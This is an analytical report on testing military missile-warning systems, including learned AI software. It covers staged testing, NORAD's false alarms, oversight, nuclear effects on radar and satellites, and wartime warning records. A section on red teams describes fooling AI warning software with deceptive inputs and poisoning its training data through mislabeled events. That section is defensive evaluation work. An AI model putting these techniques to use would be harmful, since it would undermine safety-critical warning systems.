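A simulated scene tests only the software that processes it. Faults in switches, message formats and procedures usually show up when testers run the whole system, with its crews and communication lines. The military tests the system in stages, from the developer's first trials to monitoring in daily service.

### From development to daily service

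Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its contract and technical specifications, while operational testing checks whether ordinary crews can do their job with it in realistic conditions. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of the US Air Force, describes these as traditionally separate phases. A system that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. Warning software might pass developmental testing by removing most false tracks from a set of recordings. In operational testing, a squadron would have to use the software to send correct warnings on time, even when a satellite link fails.

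Block 10, an upgrade of the SBIRS control center, went through several such tests. In one, the new system commanded the full constellation of warning satellites at once, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New SBIRS Ground Station Completes Capability Evaluation*. In another, crews sent live mission messages to the new control floor for the first time, which their commander called "our shakedown cruise" in the same magazine's *New SBIRS Ground System Clears Key Hurdle*. These tests show that the parts work together, but they are far too short to measure how often a rare error occurs.

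Strategic warning also requires certified data. Under SI 534-16, the 2011 instruction on missile warning, an office at Strategic Command certifies the data from the infrared satellites for regional and strategic use. Review boards control changes to the equipment and procedures. Hayes names the certifying office but gives no pass mark. It is also unclear whether a retrained model that processes certified data would need a new certification.

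Once a system is in service, analysts monitor its performance. The instruction's ten measures of effectiveness apply at this stage, but they are blank in the released copy. The office that manages regional warning set them, and in its reports it grades performance, analyzes events and recommends improvements. Hayes thinks the measures cover the delays described earlier, how long a message takes to reach every recipient, and how quickly crews send out a corrected trajectory or missile type. If so, they mostly measure speed, and a crew that quickly reports false alarms could still score well.

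The instruction's error categories, including false reports and mission failures, cover wrong and missing reports. However, mistyping, such as labeling a regional missile as strategic, counts only if the label is still wrong in the final report. A crew that corrects the label after two minutes has no mistyping on its record, despite the instruction's warning that the label prompts action at the strategic level. AI software may revise its answer several times during a missile's flight, so testers should record every wrong answer and how long it lasted.

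Crews must cancel a false report immediately. If a fault keeps producing false data, they must stop the output, if necessary by disabling the equipment that sends it. That ends the false alarms, but the system will miss real launches until a backup takes over. If the backup site runs the same model, it will probably produce the same false data, so the backup may need to run an older version of the model or conventional software.

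Strategic Command's rules for testing nuclear weapons are more explicit about statistics. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes an initial test to estimate a weapon's reliability and annual follow-on tests to detect any decline. A military service that can't run enough tests must request a waiver and state the risk, including how large a decline it could still detect. For one radio link to the missile silos, 99 percent connectivity is rated "green" and anything below 96 percent "red".

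A similar yearly check on warning software would catch only large declines. Suppose a system should detect 99 percent of launches, and 65 launches occur each year. If three or more misses in a year triggered an investigation, a system that met this standard would be investigated needlessly in about 3 percent of years. If the detection rate fell to 96 percent, the check would reveal the decline in only about half of years.

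### Test data in the live system

Before 1980, NORAD tested software on the same computers that produced its warnings. The false attack warning of November 1979 began when test data entered those computers. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), describes 84 computers running more than 10 million software instructions. In September 1979, two months before the false warning, the Air Force had accepted this system despite its deficiencies, according to GAO testimony from 1981.

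NORAD responded to the false alert of November 1979 by setting up a separate test facility in Colorado Springs at a cost of $16 million. The facility worked like the live system, so engineers could stress-test new software without affecting real warnings. After the chip failure of June 1980, NORAD also added a display of what the other command posts were receiving and software to check that each outgoing message matched its source data. It replaced the line-check messages that looked like blank attack warnings with ordinary test messages. GAO concluded that a false alert like the one in 1979 should not happen again.

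The Colorado test facility removed one route by which test data could enter the live system, but not all of them. In March 1980, test data had entered the live system from a West Coast radar and from a ground station in Australia, and the facility would not have prevented either incident. In 1985, Charles Bowsher, the head of GAO, told Congress that false events "have not stopped". *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (Bowsher, 1985) attributes the earlier alarms to a 46-cent chip and "lax test procedures".

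Bowsher also reported that the computers at NORAD and the three other command centers processed data differently, so they could reach different assessments of the same attack. The Air Force had recognized this in 1980, and about half the differences remained in 1985. A test facility's results can likewise differ from the live system's if its software or settings are different. NORAD's software also mixed different functions together, which made it difficult to change. After any change, engineers need to repeat the old tests as well as run new ones, because fixing one function can break another. Repeating old tests matters even more for a machine learning model, since retraining can change its answers on events it used to handle correctly.

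### Testing AI in 2023 and 2026

The National Academies found that, in 2023, the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for integrating, testing and sustaining AI. One speaker told the study committee, "We are not classically trained to do this." The few AI examples the committee knew of were tools that the Air Force had added to existing systems outside its normal acquisition process.

The committee argued that strictly separating developmental and operational testing doesn't work for AI. A deployed model will encounter conditions missing from its training data, so developers have to keep retraining it and test each version under both the old conditions and the new ones. Retraining and testing require sensors that record usable data and a way to send that data back to developers, which may be difficult in a conflict. Some self-driving cars save data when the driver's actions differ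 from the software's output. A warning system could do the same when its crew's assessment differs from its software's, though it would miss cases in which both were wrong.

AI may already be part of operational missile warning. Space Operations Command did not mention machine learning when it described FORGE, the satellite data software that a squadron at Buckley began using in September 2025. But SciTec, which makes FORGE's processing software, says it includes AI and machine learning "throughout the stack". This statement is promotional and doesn't identify which decisions the learned models make, but it is the most direct public evidence that deployed systems use more than conventional automation.

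SciTec also says it can now continuously deliver improvements to the operational system. Space Systems Command, the Space Force's acquisition arm, has announced a second operational acceptance of FORGE, which brought new capabilities into service. Frequent updates let developers fix errors quickly, but each update restarts the record of failure-free operation.

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently checks such systems for the Pentagon. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 173 systems under DOT&E oversight. The office judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The table shows how the systems performed.

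| DOT&E's judgment | Fiscal 2025 | Previous nine years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective in its mission | 4 of 11 | 89 of 167 |
| Suitable for use, including reliability and safety | 3 of 13 | 77 of 159 |
| Able to survive expected threats, including cyberattack | 6 of 12 | 40 of 132 |

These figures cover all kinds of military equipment, so they are weak evidence about missile warning. The fall in effectiveness could also be due to chance, since the office rated only 11 systems. The reasons for inadequate testing are more relevant. They include simulations without proper validation, test versions that differed from the ones in service, and networks that were off-limits to cyber testers. Any of these could leave a serious fault in warning software undiscovered.

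Less public information is available on how the warning equipment itself performs. DOT&E credits the new radar in Alaska with tracking a ballistic missile threat and passing the data to the missile defense command network, but its fuller assessment is classified. On April 25, 2025, Space Systems Command accepted a new mobile ground system for SBIRS, designed to keep working in degraded conditions. Acceptance means the system was judged ready for use, but it doesn't reveal the false alarm or missed-detection rate. The first launch of the next generation of satellites slipped to 2026, according to *Space Force’s first next-gen missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (Albon, 2025). In October 2026 the Space Force was still preparing to field the new generation, according to Albon, so most of its operational testing probably lies ahead.

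GAO found that staff cuts since May 2025 limit the "depth and breadth" of the test office's oversight, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports GAO's concern that weapons may reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". The Pentagon says the cuts will save money, but unnamed sources in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) said they were partly a reaction to the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the planned US missile defense shield.

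Golden Dome's first large tests concentrated on command software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Outsiders will find later tests harder to follow. The test office removed all its public reports from its website, and two members of Congress demanded an explanation in August 2026 (Terrill, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). The watchdog group POGO has archived copies of the annual reports, but the archive can't replace reports that the office no longer publishes.

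### What a red team adds

A red team plays the enemy and looks for ways to make a system fail. It searches for conditions that nobody thought to specify, which ordinary tests mostly miss.

Pentagon cyber testing begins with a cooperative assessment, in which testers and developers look for weaknesses together, followed by an adversarial assessment, in which the testers behave like an attacker. One Navy missile's software changed several times after the cooperative assessment, and DOT&E said it might require more cooperative testing before the adversarial assessment. More cooperative testing would also suit a warning model that developers retrain between the two assessments.

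A red team could test AI warning software with deceptive inputs, meaning signals designed to resemble an attack or hide one. It could also corrupt data in a copy of the system, for example by mislabeling training events or altering messages on their way to a command post. Software assurance, a related concern, is confidence that software does only what its makers intended and contains no vulnerabilities, including deliberately inserted ones. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Space Force's Implementation of Software Assurance* (2024) examined software assurance for the next generation of warning satellites.

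Crews need testing as well. An exercise might give them a high-confidence AI warning while the radar display stays empty, or conflicting missile counts from two command posts. This would show whether they notice the conflict, whom they call and how long they take to resolve it. Crews faced much the same problem during the 1980 chip failure.

Exercises that inject false alarms are harder to design. Under SI 534-16, voice reports in regional exercises begin with the word "exercise" repeated three times. This keeps people from mistaking the exercise for an attack, but it also tells the crew that the alarm isn't real, so the exercise can't measure whether they would have recognized a false alarm on their own. Removing the label on the live system would risk repeating the false alarm of November 1979. A separate copy of the system would be safer, with crews told that they are in an exercise but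 not which alarms are supposed to be false. The exercise should also include simulated attacks, because otherwise a crew could get a perfect score by rejecting every alarm.

If crews in such an exercise accept 5 of 50 false alarms as real, their error rate is 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 22 percent if the cases are independent. This estimate applies only to alarms like those in the exercise, and to crews who know that nothing they do will start a war.

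A red team chooses inputs that it expects to fool the software, and most of them may never occur in normal operation. If 10 of 40 such inputs succeed, that doesn't mean the software has a 25 percent false alarm rate. The searches for aircraft collisions described earlier also looked for failures, and found them about a thousand times as often as ordinary simulation did.

Estimating an error rate from red-team results would require knowing how often each input occurs in service. Engineers might find this in recordings for natural coincidences, but the frequency of deliberate deception depends on the enemy, who would not choose among the 40 inputs at random. An enemy who knew the one input that worked could use it every time, so a success rate of 1 in 40 might be as dangerous as 10 in 40. A score of zero does not put an upper limit on the error rate either, because the team may have lacked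 time, skill or access to the software. The useful results are the specific weaknesses the team finds and whether each attack still works after the developers have tried to fix the weakness.

### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) defines a fail-safe review as a comprehensive, independent and periodic review meant to make nuclear and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. A US law required the defense secretary to commission independent reviewers to examine how safe, secure and reliable the country's nuclear weapons and supporting systems are, according to the European Leadership Network's *Global nuclear fail safe meeting summaries and related documents*. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* reports that the review finished in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing.

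Advocates want every nuclear-armed state to do the same. They have held workshops with non-governmental partners in China, India, Pakistan, France and the United Kingdom. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* points out that each country can review its own systems without negotiating a treaty. But other countries may have no way to check how thorough the review was or whether anyone acted on it.

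Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants future reviews to cover AI throughout the nuclear enterprise, including intelligence analysis and decision support. Williams warns that earlier reviews may have assumed systems behave largely as designed and that human judgment stays central. A review team would need both AI and nuclear expertise, because people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

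The American review ended before FORGE's new software entered service in September 2025, so it could have examined plans for that software but not its operational record. A review every few years will also miss most versions of software that changes continuously, but it could still examine the rules on who approves an update, which tests it must pass and how quickly crews can return to the previous version.

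Reviewers would need FORGE's release history to judge whether current testing is good enough. For each version, the history should show what changed, which tests the developers repeated, and how many false reports and mission failures occurred before and after the update. Reviewers would also need the red-team findings, the date of each fix, and the result of trying the same attack again. If versions regularly entered service without developers repeating the old tests, good results from an earlier version would be weak evidence of how well the version now in use performs.

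## Whether performance holds in a nuclear war

A system that performs well in peacetime might not do so in a nuclear war, which would destroy some sensors and change what the others receive. The first missiles of an attack would normally rise through undisturbed air, so peacetime error rates are most relevant to the first few minutes. They are less relevant if the attacker begins with a high-altitude nuclear explosion, or if a regional nuclear war has already disturbed the atmosphere. They also become less relevant once the first warheads arrive, when leaders still need to know whether more missiles are coming and from where.

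### How nuclear explosions disturb the sensors

The main public account is an American government handbook by Samuel Glasstone and Philip Dolan, *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1977). Its chapter *Radio and Radar Effects* explains that an explosion ionizes the air, which means it knocks electrons loose from atoms and molecules. A passing radar wave makes these electrons vibrate, and they lose the wave's energy when they collide with other particles. Outside the fireball, most of this absorption happens in a layer 10 miles thick, about 40 miles up. For a wave that crosses the layer at an angle *i* from the vertical, the loss is roughly:

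loss in decibels ≈ 0.4 × (*N*/*f*²) × sec *i*

Here *N* is the number of free electrons per cubic centimeter and *f* is the frequency in megahertz. A loss of 10 decibels leaves a tenth of the signal, and 30 decibels leaves a thousandth, enough to make a radar much less effective.

Suppose a 400-megahertz radar is pointed at a low angle, so that sec *i* is 5. Its signal crosses the layer twice, going out and coming back, so a total loss of 30 decibels requires about 1.2 million electrons per cubic centimeter. The normal daytime density is between 100 and 1,000. Smaller losses also matter. A radar's range varies with the fourth root of signal strength, so losing 10 decibels would cut a 5,000-kilometer range to about 2,800. That would shorten the warning of a warhead traveling at 7 kilometers a second by about five minutes.

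A nuclear fireball blocks radar signals at 10 gigahertz and below for tens of seconds to a few minutes. A one-megaton explosion at sea level makes a fireball only about 0.6 miles wide after one second, but an explosion above about 65 miles can create an ionized region that grows to a few hundred miles across within minutes. From 600 miles away, a region 300 miles wide would block about 28 degrees, nearly a quarter of the view of a radar face that covers 120 degrees.

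Glasstone and Dolan describe several other ways ionized air affects radar. The last column lists the warning errors that seem most likely to result.

| Effect | What happens to the radar signal | Likely warning error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absorption | The echo becomes too weak to detect | Missed or late detection |
| Refraction | The path bends, so the direction is wrong | Wrong launch or impact point |
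| Dispersion | Different frequencies arrive at different times, so the distance is wrong | Wrong launch or impact point |
| Clutter | Ionized air or debris sends back its own echoes | False alarm, or a hidden missile |
| Scintillation | The echo flickers and its apparent position wanders | Lost track or wrong missile type |

Infrared satellites have different problems, and there is less public data on these problems. A nearby fireball can outshine a rocket plume and blind part of the detector. Fireballs may stay above 1,000 kelvin for a few hundred seconds, hot enough to glow strongly in infrared. Radiation that strikes a detector can also free electrons inside it, which the electronics then register as light. After an explosion above 65 miles, electrons from the radioactive debris can spread into a shell around the Earth within hours, so this radiation could reach satellites far from the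 explosion.

A nuclear explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, a brief burst of energy that can damage electronics on the ground. Even if a sensor survives, its data may not arrive. Satellite links in the ultra-high-frequency band can fail for a few minutes over areas up to a few hundred miles in radius, and some long-range radio can fail for hours over thousands of miles. Even an outage of a few minutes could be too long, because leaders facing a submarine-launched missile may have only about three minutes to decide how to respond.

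### The tests of 1958 and 1962

Most of the evidence comes from a few American tests over the Pacific. The Fish Bowl series of 1962 included five high-altitude nuclear explosions, and the Defense Atomic Support Agency lists studying effects on radar and communications among the series' objectives. The table gives some of the results in the handbook.

| Test | Yield and altitude | Reported effect |
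| --- | --- | --- |
| Teak, 1958 | Megaton range, 48 miles | Disturbed the upper ionosphere for many hours, over more than 1,000 miles in radius |
| Starfish Prime, 1962 | 1.4 megatons, 250 miles | Blacked out some Pacific radio circuits for about 30 seconds |
| King Fish, 1962 | Under a megaton, between 55 and 95 miles | Forced a radio circuit from Midway to Kauai to use reduced bandwidth for 21 minutes |

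These figures don't apply directly to warning radars. The circuits affected by Starfish Prime and King Fish worked by scattering radio waves off the upper atmosphere, usually at lower frequencies than warning radars use. By the formula above, the same ionized layer would absorb 64 times as many decibels at 50 megahertz as at 400. Absorption that blocked such a circuit might therefore barely weaken a warning radar's signal.

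Glasstone and Dolan caution that the tests did not necessarily use the yields and altitudes that would disrupt communications most. They also say that changes in air chemistry greatly complicate predictions for multiple explosions, which a nuclear war would involve. The United States and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere and in space by treaty in 1963, so the American tests predate every warning satellite now in service.

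Engineers must now rely on the old data, radiation tests of components, and physics codes that calculate how an explosion changes the air. A component test can show whether a detector recovers after a burst of radiation, but not whether software can find a plume in the resulting image. According to the 1977 handbook, absorption around a fireball can be calculated with reasonable reliability, but noise, distortion and changes in direction cannot be treated quantitatively. Physics codes have presumably improved since then, but nobody has been able to check them against new high-altitude explosions.

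### Why peacetime error rates don't carry over

*Distribution shift* means that a model's inputs in use differ from those in its training data, which usually makes a learned model less accurate. Suppose a share *w* of wartime inputs is unlike anything in peacetime, and the rest are the same as before. If the peacetime error rate is *e*, all that testers can guarantee about the wartime rate is that it is no higher than:

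(1 − *w*) × *e* + *w*

If the software wrongly reports 1 harmless event in a million in peacetime, and 1 percent of harmless events in wartime are of a new kind, the wartime false alarm rate could be as high as about 1 in 100, because the software might misreport every event of the new kind. Similarly, if it misses 1 percent of launches in peacetime, and half of wartime launches rise through disturbed air, it could miss just over half of all wartime launches. The actual rates might be much lower, but peacetime data can't show that.

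More noise can increase both errors at once. The table takes the earlier bell-curve detector and doubles the random variation in its scores.

| Noise | Threshold | False alarms per harmless event | Attacks missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 4 | 0.003 percent | 2.3 percent |
| Doubled | 4 | 2.3 percent | 16 percent |
| Doubled | 8 | 0.003 percent | 84 percent |

If noise doubled and the threshold stayed the same, 3,000 harmless events a year would cause a false alarm about every five days instead of every 11 years. Raising the threshold to 8 would restore the old false alarm rate, but the system would miss most attacks. At that noise level, no threshold could bring both error rates below about 7 percent.

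### Attacks on the sensors

An enemy can cause some of these problems without a nuclear weapon. Jamming means transmitting noise at a radar's frequency, which can hide real targets or create false ones. Decoys imitate warheads, so they could make the radar overestimate the size of the attack, though they wouldn't hide the launch from satellites.

An enemy can also attack the sensors. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) describes two Ukrainian drone attacks in May 2024 on sites in Russia's strategic warning system. The attack at Armavir damaged at least one of two radars. At Orsk, about 1,500 kilometers from Ukrainian-held territory, satellite images showed signs of fire near the radar but no damage to it. Defence Blog's *Ukrainian drones attack Russian radar for detection of ballistic missiles* reports an April 17 attack on a long-range radar at Kovylkino.

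Ukrainian sources said the Armavir and Orsk radars monitored Ukrainian forces. Nuclear policy expert James Acton calculated that Armavir could cover only a narrow part of southern Ukraine and that Orsk was unlikely to play any meaningful role in the war. American officials worried that Russia might interpret the attacks on the radars as an attempt to weaken its nuclear deterrent. The attacks are also a reason to doubt the crisis rule that treats the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of nuclear attack, because an enemy may hit a warning radar for reasons unrelated to a nuclear strike.

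Iran attacked warning sensors on a larger scale in the war that began on February 28, 2026. *Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings* (Reo, Magdy and Toropin, 2026) reports that early-warning systems were among Iran's first targets. Iranian strikes reportedly destroyed a portable American radar in Jordan, one of only 13 the Army had, and significantly damaged a $1.1 billion early-warning radar in Qatar. *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the strikes also hit satellite communications and a radar plane. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center told Scanlon that the pattern suggested deliberate targeting.

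The Qatari radar has three faces that together cover every direction out to 5,000 kilometers. The Aviationist (2026) reported that satellite images suggested damage to one face, but could not determine whether the radar still worked. If one face failed and the threats were spread evenly around the radar, its coverage would fall to two thirds. Under the 2011 American instruction on missile warning, that would lower its rating from "green" to "yellow".

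Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a sensor is still working. Reuters reported on November 13 that Iran's Guards said they had targeted a US early-warning radar in Bahrain (*Iran's Guards say they targeted a US early-warning radar in Bahrain*, 2026). US Central Command denied that the radar had been destroyed and said it had intercepted two drones (CNA, *Iran targeted US radar system in Bahrain*, 2026).

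A destroyed radar is especially dangerous if the software treats missing data as a clear sky. The illustrative radar used earlier detects 99 percent of attacks, so if it is working and detects nothing, the odds of an attack fall about a hundredfold. A destroyed radar's silence provides no evidence against an attack. If a fused model treats the two cases alike, an attacker could destroy the radar before the other missiles arrive and lower the model's estimated odds of an attack about a hundredfold.

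### Testing for graceful degradation

Hayes explains that the American instruction distinguishes two kinds of warning that must work during an attack. *Survivable* warning may slow down but must stay accurate and unambiguous until the enemy physically destroys the equipment. *Endurable* warning must last through every phase of a war, with "predictable and graceful performance degradation" as conditions worsen.

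In peacetime, most warning data travels over fast links that aren't built to survive an attack. A slower, survivable link carries backup copies, and software at the receiving center discards the duplicates. A learned model that needs the full data from the fast link might fail on the slow one even if every sensor survived. Testers should also check what happens when the fast copy arrives damaged, because the software might count the slow copy as a second missile.

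The equipment meant to outlast the fixed sites travels on trucks. The DoD Inspector General (2015) described an older version with six convoys, each carrying data processors and communications equipment in shelters hardened against electromagnetic pulse. The Air Force aimed to have a replacement fully operational by fiscal 2019, but the Inspector General warned that no single office managed the whole project. The replacement, which the Space Force accepted in April 2025, processes data from both the infrared satellites and the sensors that detect nuclear explosions, according to Space Systems Command's *USSF reinforces resilience of National missile warning architecture*. The announcement doesn't mention machine learning. If developers add a learned model, they will have to keep the trucks' copy up to date, or the backup could assess the same attack differently from the main site.

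Testers could check for graceful degradation by taking recordings that developers have never seen and making them worse in small steps. They could weaken the signal, add noise and glare, remove sensors, and delay or damage messages. Before each run, the developers would write down the false alarm and missed-detection rates they expected. The degradation would be predictable if the results matched these expectations, and graceful if neither rate suddenly jumped. Because a system can degrade gracefully until it is useless, the military would still need to set limits on both rates.

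Ten sensors and links, each either working or lost, give 1,024 combinations. Testers could replay the same 300 launches through every combination, and detecting all 300 in a given combination would show a detection rate of at least 99 percent for it. But if the true rate were just below 99 percent in every combination, about 50 would still pass by luck, so testers would need to repeat the most important combinations with new recordings. They would also depend on physics codes to simulate the nuclear effects, so passing would show graceful degradation only under simulated disturbances.

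### Training on simulated disturbance

A learned model might still work better in a disturbed sky than fixed rules do. Developers can train it on thousands of simulated scenes with glare, noise and missing sensors, while a rule tuned to an undisturbed sky may fail as soon as the noise rises. The model could also learn features that remain detectable despite the noise, such as how a plume moves and brightens over several seconds.

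The evidence on whether performance would hold in a nuclear war is mostly indirect. In image recognition, training on distorted pictures usually improves accuracy on the same kinds of distortion, but often helps much less with unfamiliar ones. There seems to be no public comparison of learned and conventional missile warning software under simulated nuclear effects. A fair comparison would need a good conventional system, because such systems can raise their detection thresholds automatically as noise increases.

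Training on simulated data can also introduce a new error. If every disturbed scene in the training data comes from a simulated attack, the model may learn that a disturbed sky means an attack. A solar storm or a nuclear explosion in a distant war could then set off a false alarm. Developers can reduce this risk by including many disturbed scenes without an attack.

Natural disturbances such as solar flares could provide a limited real-world test of whether the software's errors rise as predicted under mild disturbance. Glasstone and Dolan say that a flare can increase the number of electrons in the lowest layer of the ionosphere tenfold, but weakening the 400-megahertz radar's signal by 30 decibels would take a more than thousandfold increase.

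If usable radar recordings of the 1962 high-altitude nuclear tests survive, an independent group could withhold them from developers, add modern missile tracks to the recorded disturbances, and test learned and conventional software on the result. If the learned software's error rates rose more slowly than the conventional software's, that would be good evidence for using it with radar. Infrared software would be harder to test this way, because no warning satellite now in service has recorded a high-altitude nuclear explosion.

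## What conventional missile wars show

Warning satellites have observed many conventional missile attacks but never a nuclear one. Iran alone has fired roughly 1,900 ballistic missiles at Israel and the United Arab Emirates since April 2024. These wars provide the largest set of real attacks for evaluating missile warning. They also help with a problem in peacetime testing, because a missile that lands on a city proves there was a launch even if every sensor missed it.

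### Launches, alerts and hits

Published figures for the 12-day war between Iran and Israel in June 2025 vary with what each source counted. *The Israel-Iran war by the numbers, after 12 days of fighting* (Fabian, 2025) gives the Israeli military's figures, while Alma Center's *Summary of Iran-Israel War on the Israeli Front* gives different ones.

| June 2025 | Israeli military | Alma Center |
| --- | --- | --- |
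| Ballistic missiles fired at Israel | about 550 | 525 |
| Hits | at least 31, in populated areas or on critical sites | 50 to 60, on the home front |
| Share of missiles intercepted | about 90 percent | 86 percent |
| Alerts to civilians | over 21,000 | not given |

Alerts far outnumber missiles because one missile can set off alerts in dozens of places, and drones set off some too. More than 99 percent of these alerts would be false if "false" meant that nothing hit the place that received the alert, but probably very few would be if it meant that nobody had launched anything.

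The interception rate is a poor measure of warning, since a missile can get past the interceptors after a perfect warning. Counts of detected missiles can't be used to measure missed detections either. According to Aletihad, the UAE had detected 253 Iranian ballistic missiles by March 9, 2026. It destroyed 233, while 18 fell into the sea and two landed in the country. These outcomes account for all 253, but a missile that nobody detected would not be in that total.

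Calculating a missed-detection rate would require an independent count of launches and a count of those for which a warning arrived in time. No government seems to have published both for any of these wars.

### False alarms in the 1991 Gulf War

The best public record of wartime false alarms covers the 1991 Gulf War. GulfLINK's *False Alarms and False Targets*, a Pentagon review, found at least 60 false alarms among coalition forces in the Kuwait theater, or more than one a day over the six-week war. Satellites detected real launches of Iraq's Scud missiles and gave about six minutes' warning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*.

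The reviewers blamed most of the false alarms on misread infrared data. Exploding bombs, flares and burning weapons depots produce sudden heat. This explanation is partly a guess, inferred from how quickly commanders canceled the alerts. At least two other alarms came from signals of a radar that Scud units used to track weather balloons. False alarms became less frequent after the first eight days, possibly because crews improved their judgment or procedures.

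Some false alarms came from mistaking test launches for attacks. US Space Command issued five false alarms in the last week of December 1990, before the Gulf War fighting began, and three of them were responses to real Iraqi test launches. Other alarms were sent too widely. A declassified Marine Corps document on GulfLINK (1997) includes the complaint that "too many alarms were false" and describes one alert that reached every base in the region.

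Reports from the ground sometimes seemed to confirm attacks that had not happened. During a false alarm on January 17, units reported missile impacts and even collected supposed Scud fragments. The next day, a Patriot air defense battery was credited with the first combat interception of a ballistic missile, but Arms Control Wonk's *Missile Defender Day* explains that there was no missile. The first real attack on the theater came on January 20. GulfLINK's *Analysis of CURR Scud Incident List* traces at least two reports of successful interceptions to the same false target, so treating each report as independent confirmation would have counted one error more than once.

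The Patriot errors had a different cause from the satellite errors. Stray signals from friendly aircraft, airport radars and other equipment entered the back of the Patriot radar, and flawed software treated them as missiles. The Pentagon review counted 20 false targets, and batteries fired 22 or 24 interceptors at them. The satellites had given no warning before the false targets appeared on January 18, so a rule requiring satellite confirmation might have prevented that day's launches. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and their crews had no part in the decision to fire.

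The Army changed the software, put makeshift shrouds on the radars and let operators decide when to fire. The reviewers found no false engagements after January 23. They tentatively credit the technical fixes, but no one can tell how much the operators contributed.

Messmer notes that Patriots shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 despite having human operators in the loop. This was a different kind of error: the radar had detected real objects, but the system misclassified them and the crews had very little time to notice. Checking only whether an object was present would not have helped.

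### Iranian barrages from 2020 to 2026

In January 2020 Iran fired more than a dozen ballistic missiles at US forces at Al Asad air base in Iraq. Intelligence had suggested an attack was likely, so the Space Force pointed its satellites' staring sensors at Iran's launch sites, according to *The origins and evolution of the Defense Support Program*. The troops had time to take cover. The warning succeeded, but it shows only what the sensors can do when crews already know roughly where to look.

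Two larger attacks on Israel followed in 2024. In April Iran launched about 120 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles and 170 drones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning* describes American crews of about half a dozen people working on each track, with a second operator checking the first. They used the infrared satellites and large radars that also warn of an attack on North America. In October Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles. In the same magazine's *‘Even Better’*, a Space Force major said the data were more accurate and the warning times "a lot better" than in April, but gave no numbers.

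Both articles rely on the crews' own accounts, and neither reports how many launches the crews missed or how many false reports they sent. Still, they are the best public evidence that the American system can process a large barrage. The crews' usual script took too long for a barrage, so by October they had a shortened report with only the critical information. A good record on single launches with the full script therefore wouldn't show how often crews make mistakes with the shortened report.

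In June 2025 Israelis received warnings up to 30 minutes before missiles arrived, according to Long War Journal's *More than 30 Iranian ballistic missiles strike Israel in 4 days* (2025). A ballistic missile takes about 12 minutes to fly from Iran to Israel, so a 30-minute warning must have been issued before launch, presumably based on intelligence about preparations. An official told The Jewish Chronicle that preliminary alerts go out eight to ten minutes before arrival, which is consistent with launch detection.

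The clearest known miss of that war happened in Haifa on June 22. Phones received an early warning, but no sirens sounded before a missile hit a residential area. The military first suspected that one of its own interceptors had crashed there, according to a Times of Israel report archived on Airwars. An investigation then found a "pinpoint technical failure" in detecting the warhead, according to a later Airwars report. Ynet reported that the warhead had separated in flight and that interceptors went after another part of the missile. Israel had detected the attack but not the separated warhead, so whether this counts as a missed detection depends on whether the tester scores launches or warheads.

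Fighting resumed on a larger scale in 2026. Iran fired 550 missiles at Israel in 40 days, according to the Home Front Command, the part of the Israeli military that warns civilians (Israel Hayom, *Iran's next war could hit Israel faster than ever*, 2026). By April 6 the UAE had engaged another 519 missiles (Aletihad, *UAE air defences successfully intercept 12 ballistic missiles, 2 cruise missiles*, 2026).

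The Jerusalem Post reported that at the start of the war, Israelis got a general warning 10 to 20 minutes ahead and a siren about 90 seconds ahead. By March 6, the early warning for some barrages had shrunk to between one and three minutes. The military attributed this to unspecified "operational factors" affecting detection and denied a technical fault (Fabian, 2026, *IDF operational factors rather than technical issues responsible for shorter-than-usual early warnings*).

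American accounts are more positive. General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, said in April that the United States could detect Iranian launches and inform its forces and national leaders "in real time" (Combs, 2026, *No one can hear you screen*). Diálogo Américas' *Space, Cyber Significant Factors in Operation Epic Fury* says that infrared satellites detect launches within seconds. But a detection time measured at the satellite can't show whether a warning arrived in time, because someone must still work out where the missile is going and decide whom to warn. Both accounts could therefore be true while civilians still got only a minute or two of warning.

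### Errors in public alerts

Some of the best-known false missile warnings did not come from sensors, so better detectors would not have prevented them. In January 2018, during a shift change, Hawaii's emergency agency told the public that a ballistic missile was on its way. *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* quotes the official finding that the employee who sent the alert had mistaken a drill for a real attack.

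Israel has had several errors of this kind:

- During the June 2025 war, a technical failure in the alert system left cities including Ramat Gan and Rishon Lezion without warning before a barrage, Ynet reported.
- One morning in the same month, an alert from 7:12 reached some phones at about 10:15, according to Israel National News. It described a real attack but was three hours late.
- The day after the June ceasefire, an internal check of the system sent many Israelis a false message to expect alarms, Israel National News reported.
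- A malfunction sent false warnings to phones in central Israel on another occasion, according to JNS's *Technical glitch triggers false missile warning in central Israel*.

The Home Front Command also ended a warning too early. In the last hours before the 2025 ceasefire, Iran fired about 20 missiles in several small salvos. The military said the command "erred" by lifting all restrictions after the first salvo, according to Ynet's *IDF on morning barrages*. A test that scores each launch separately might not count this as an error, even though it endangered people who had just left their shelters.

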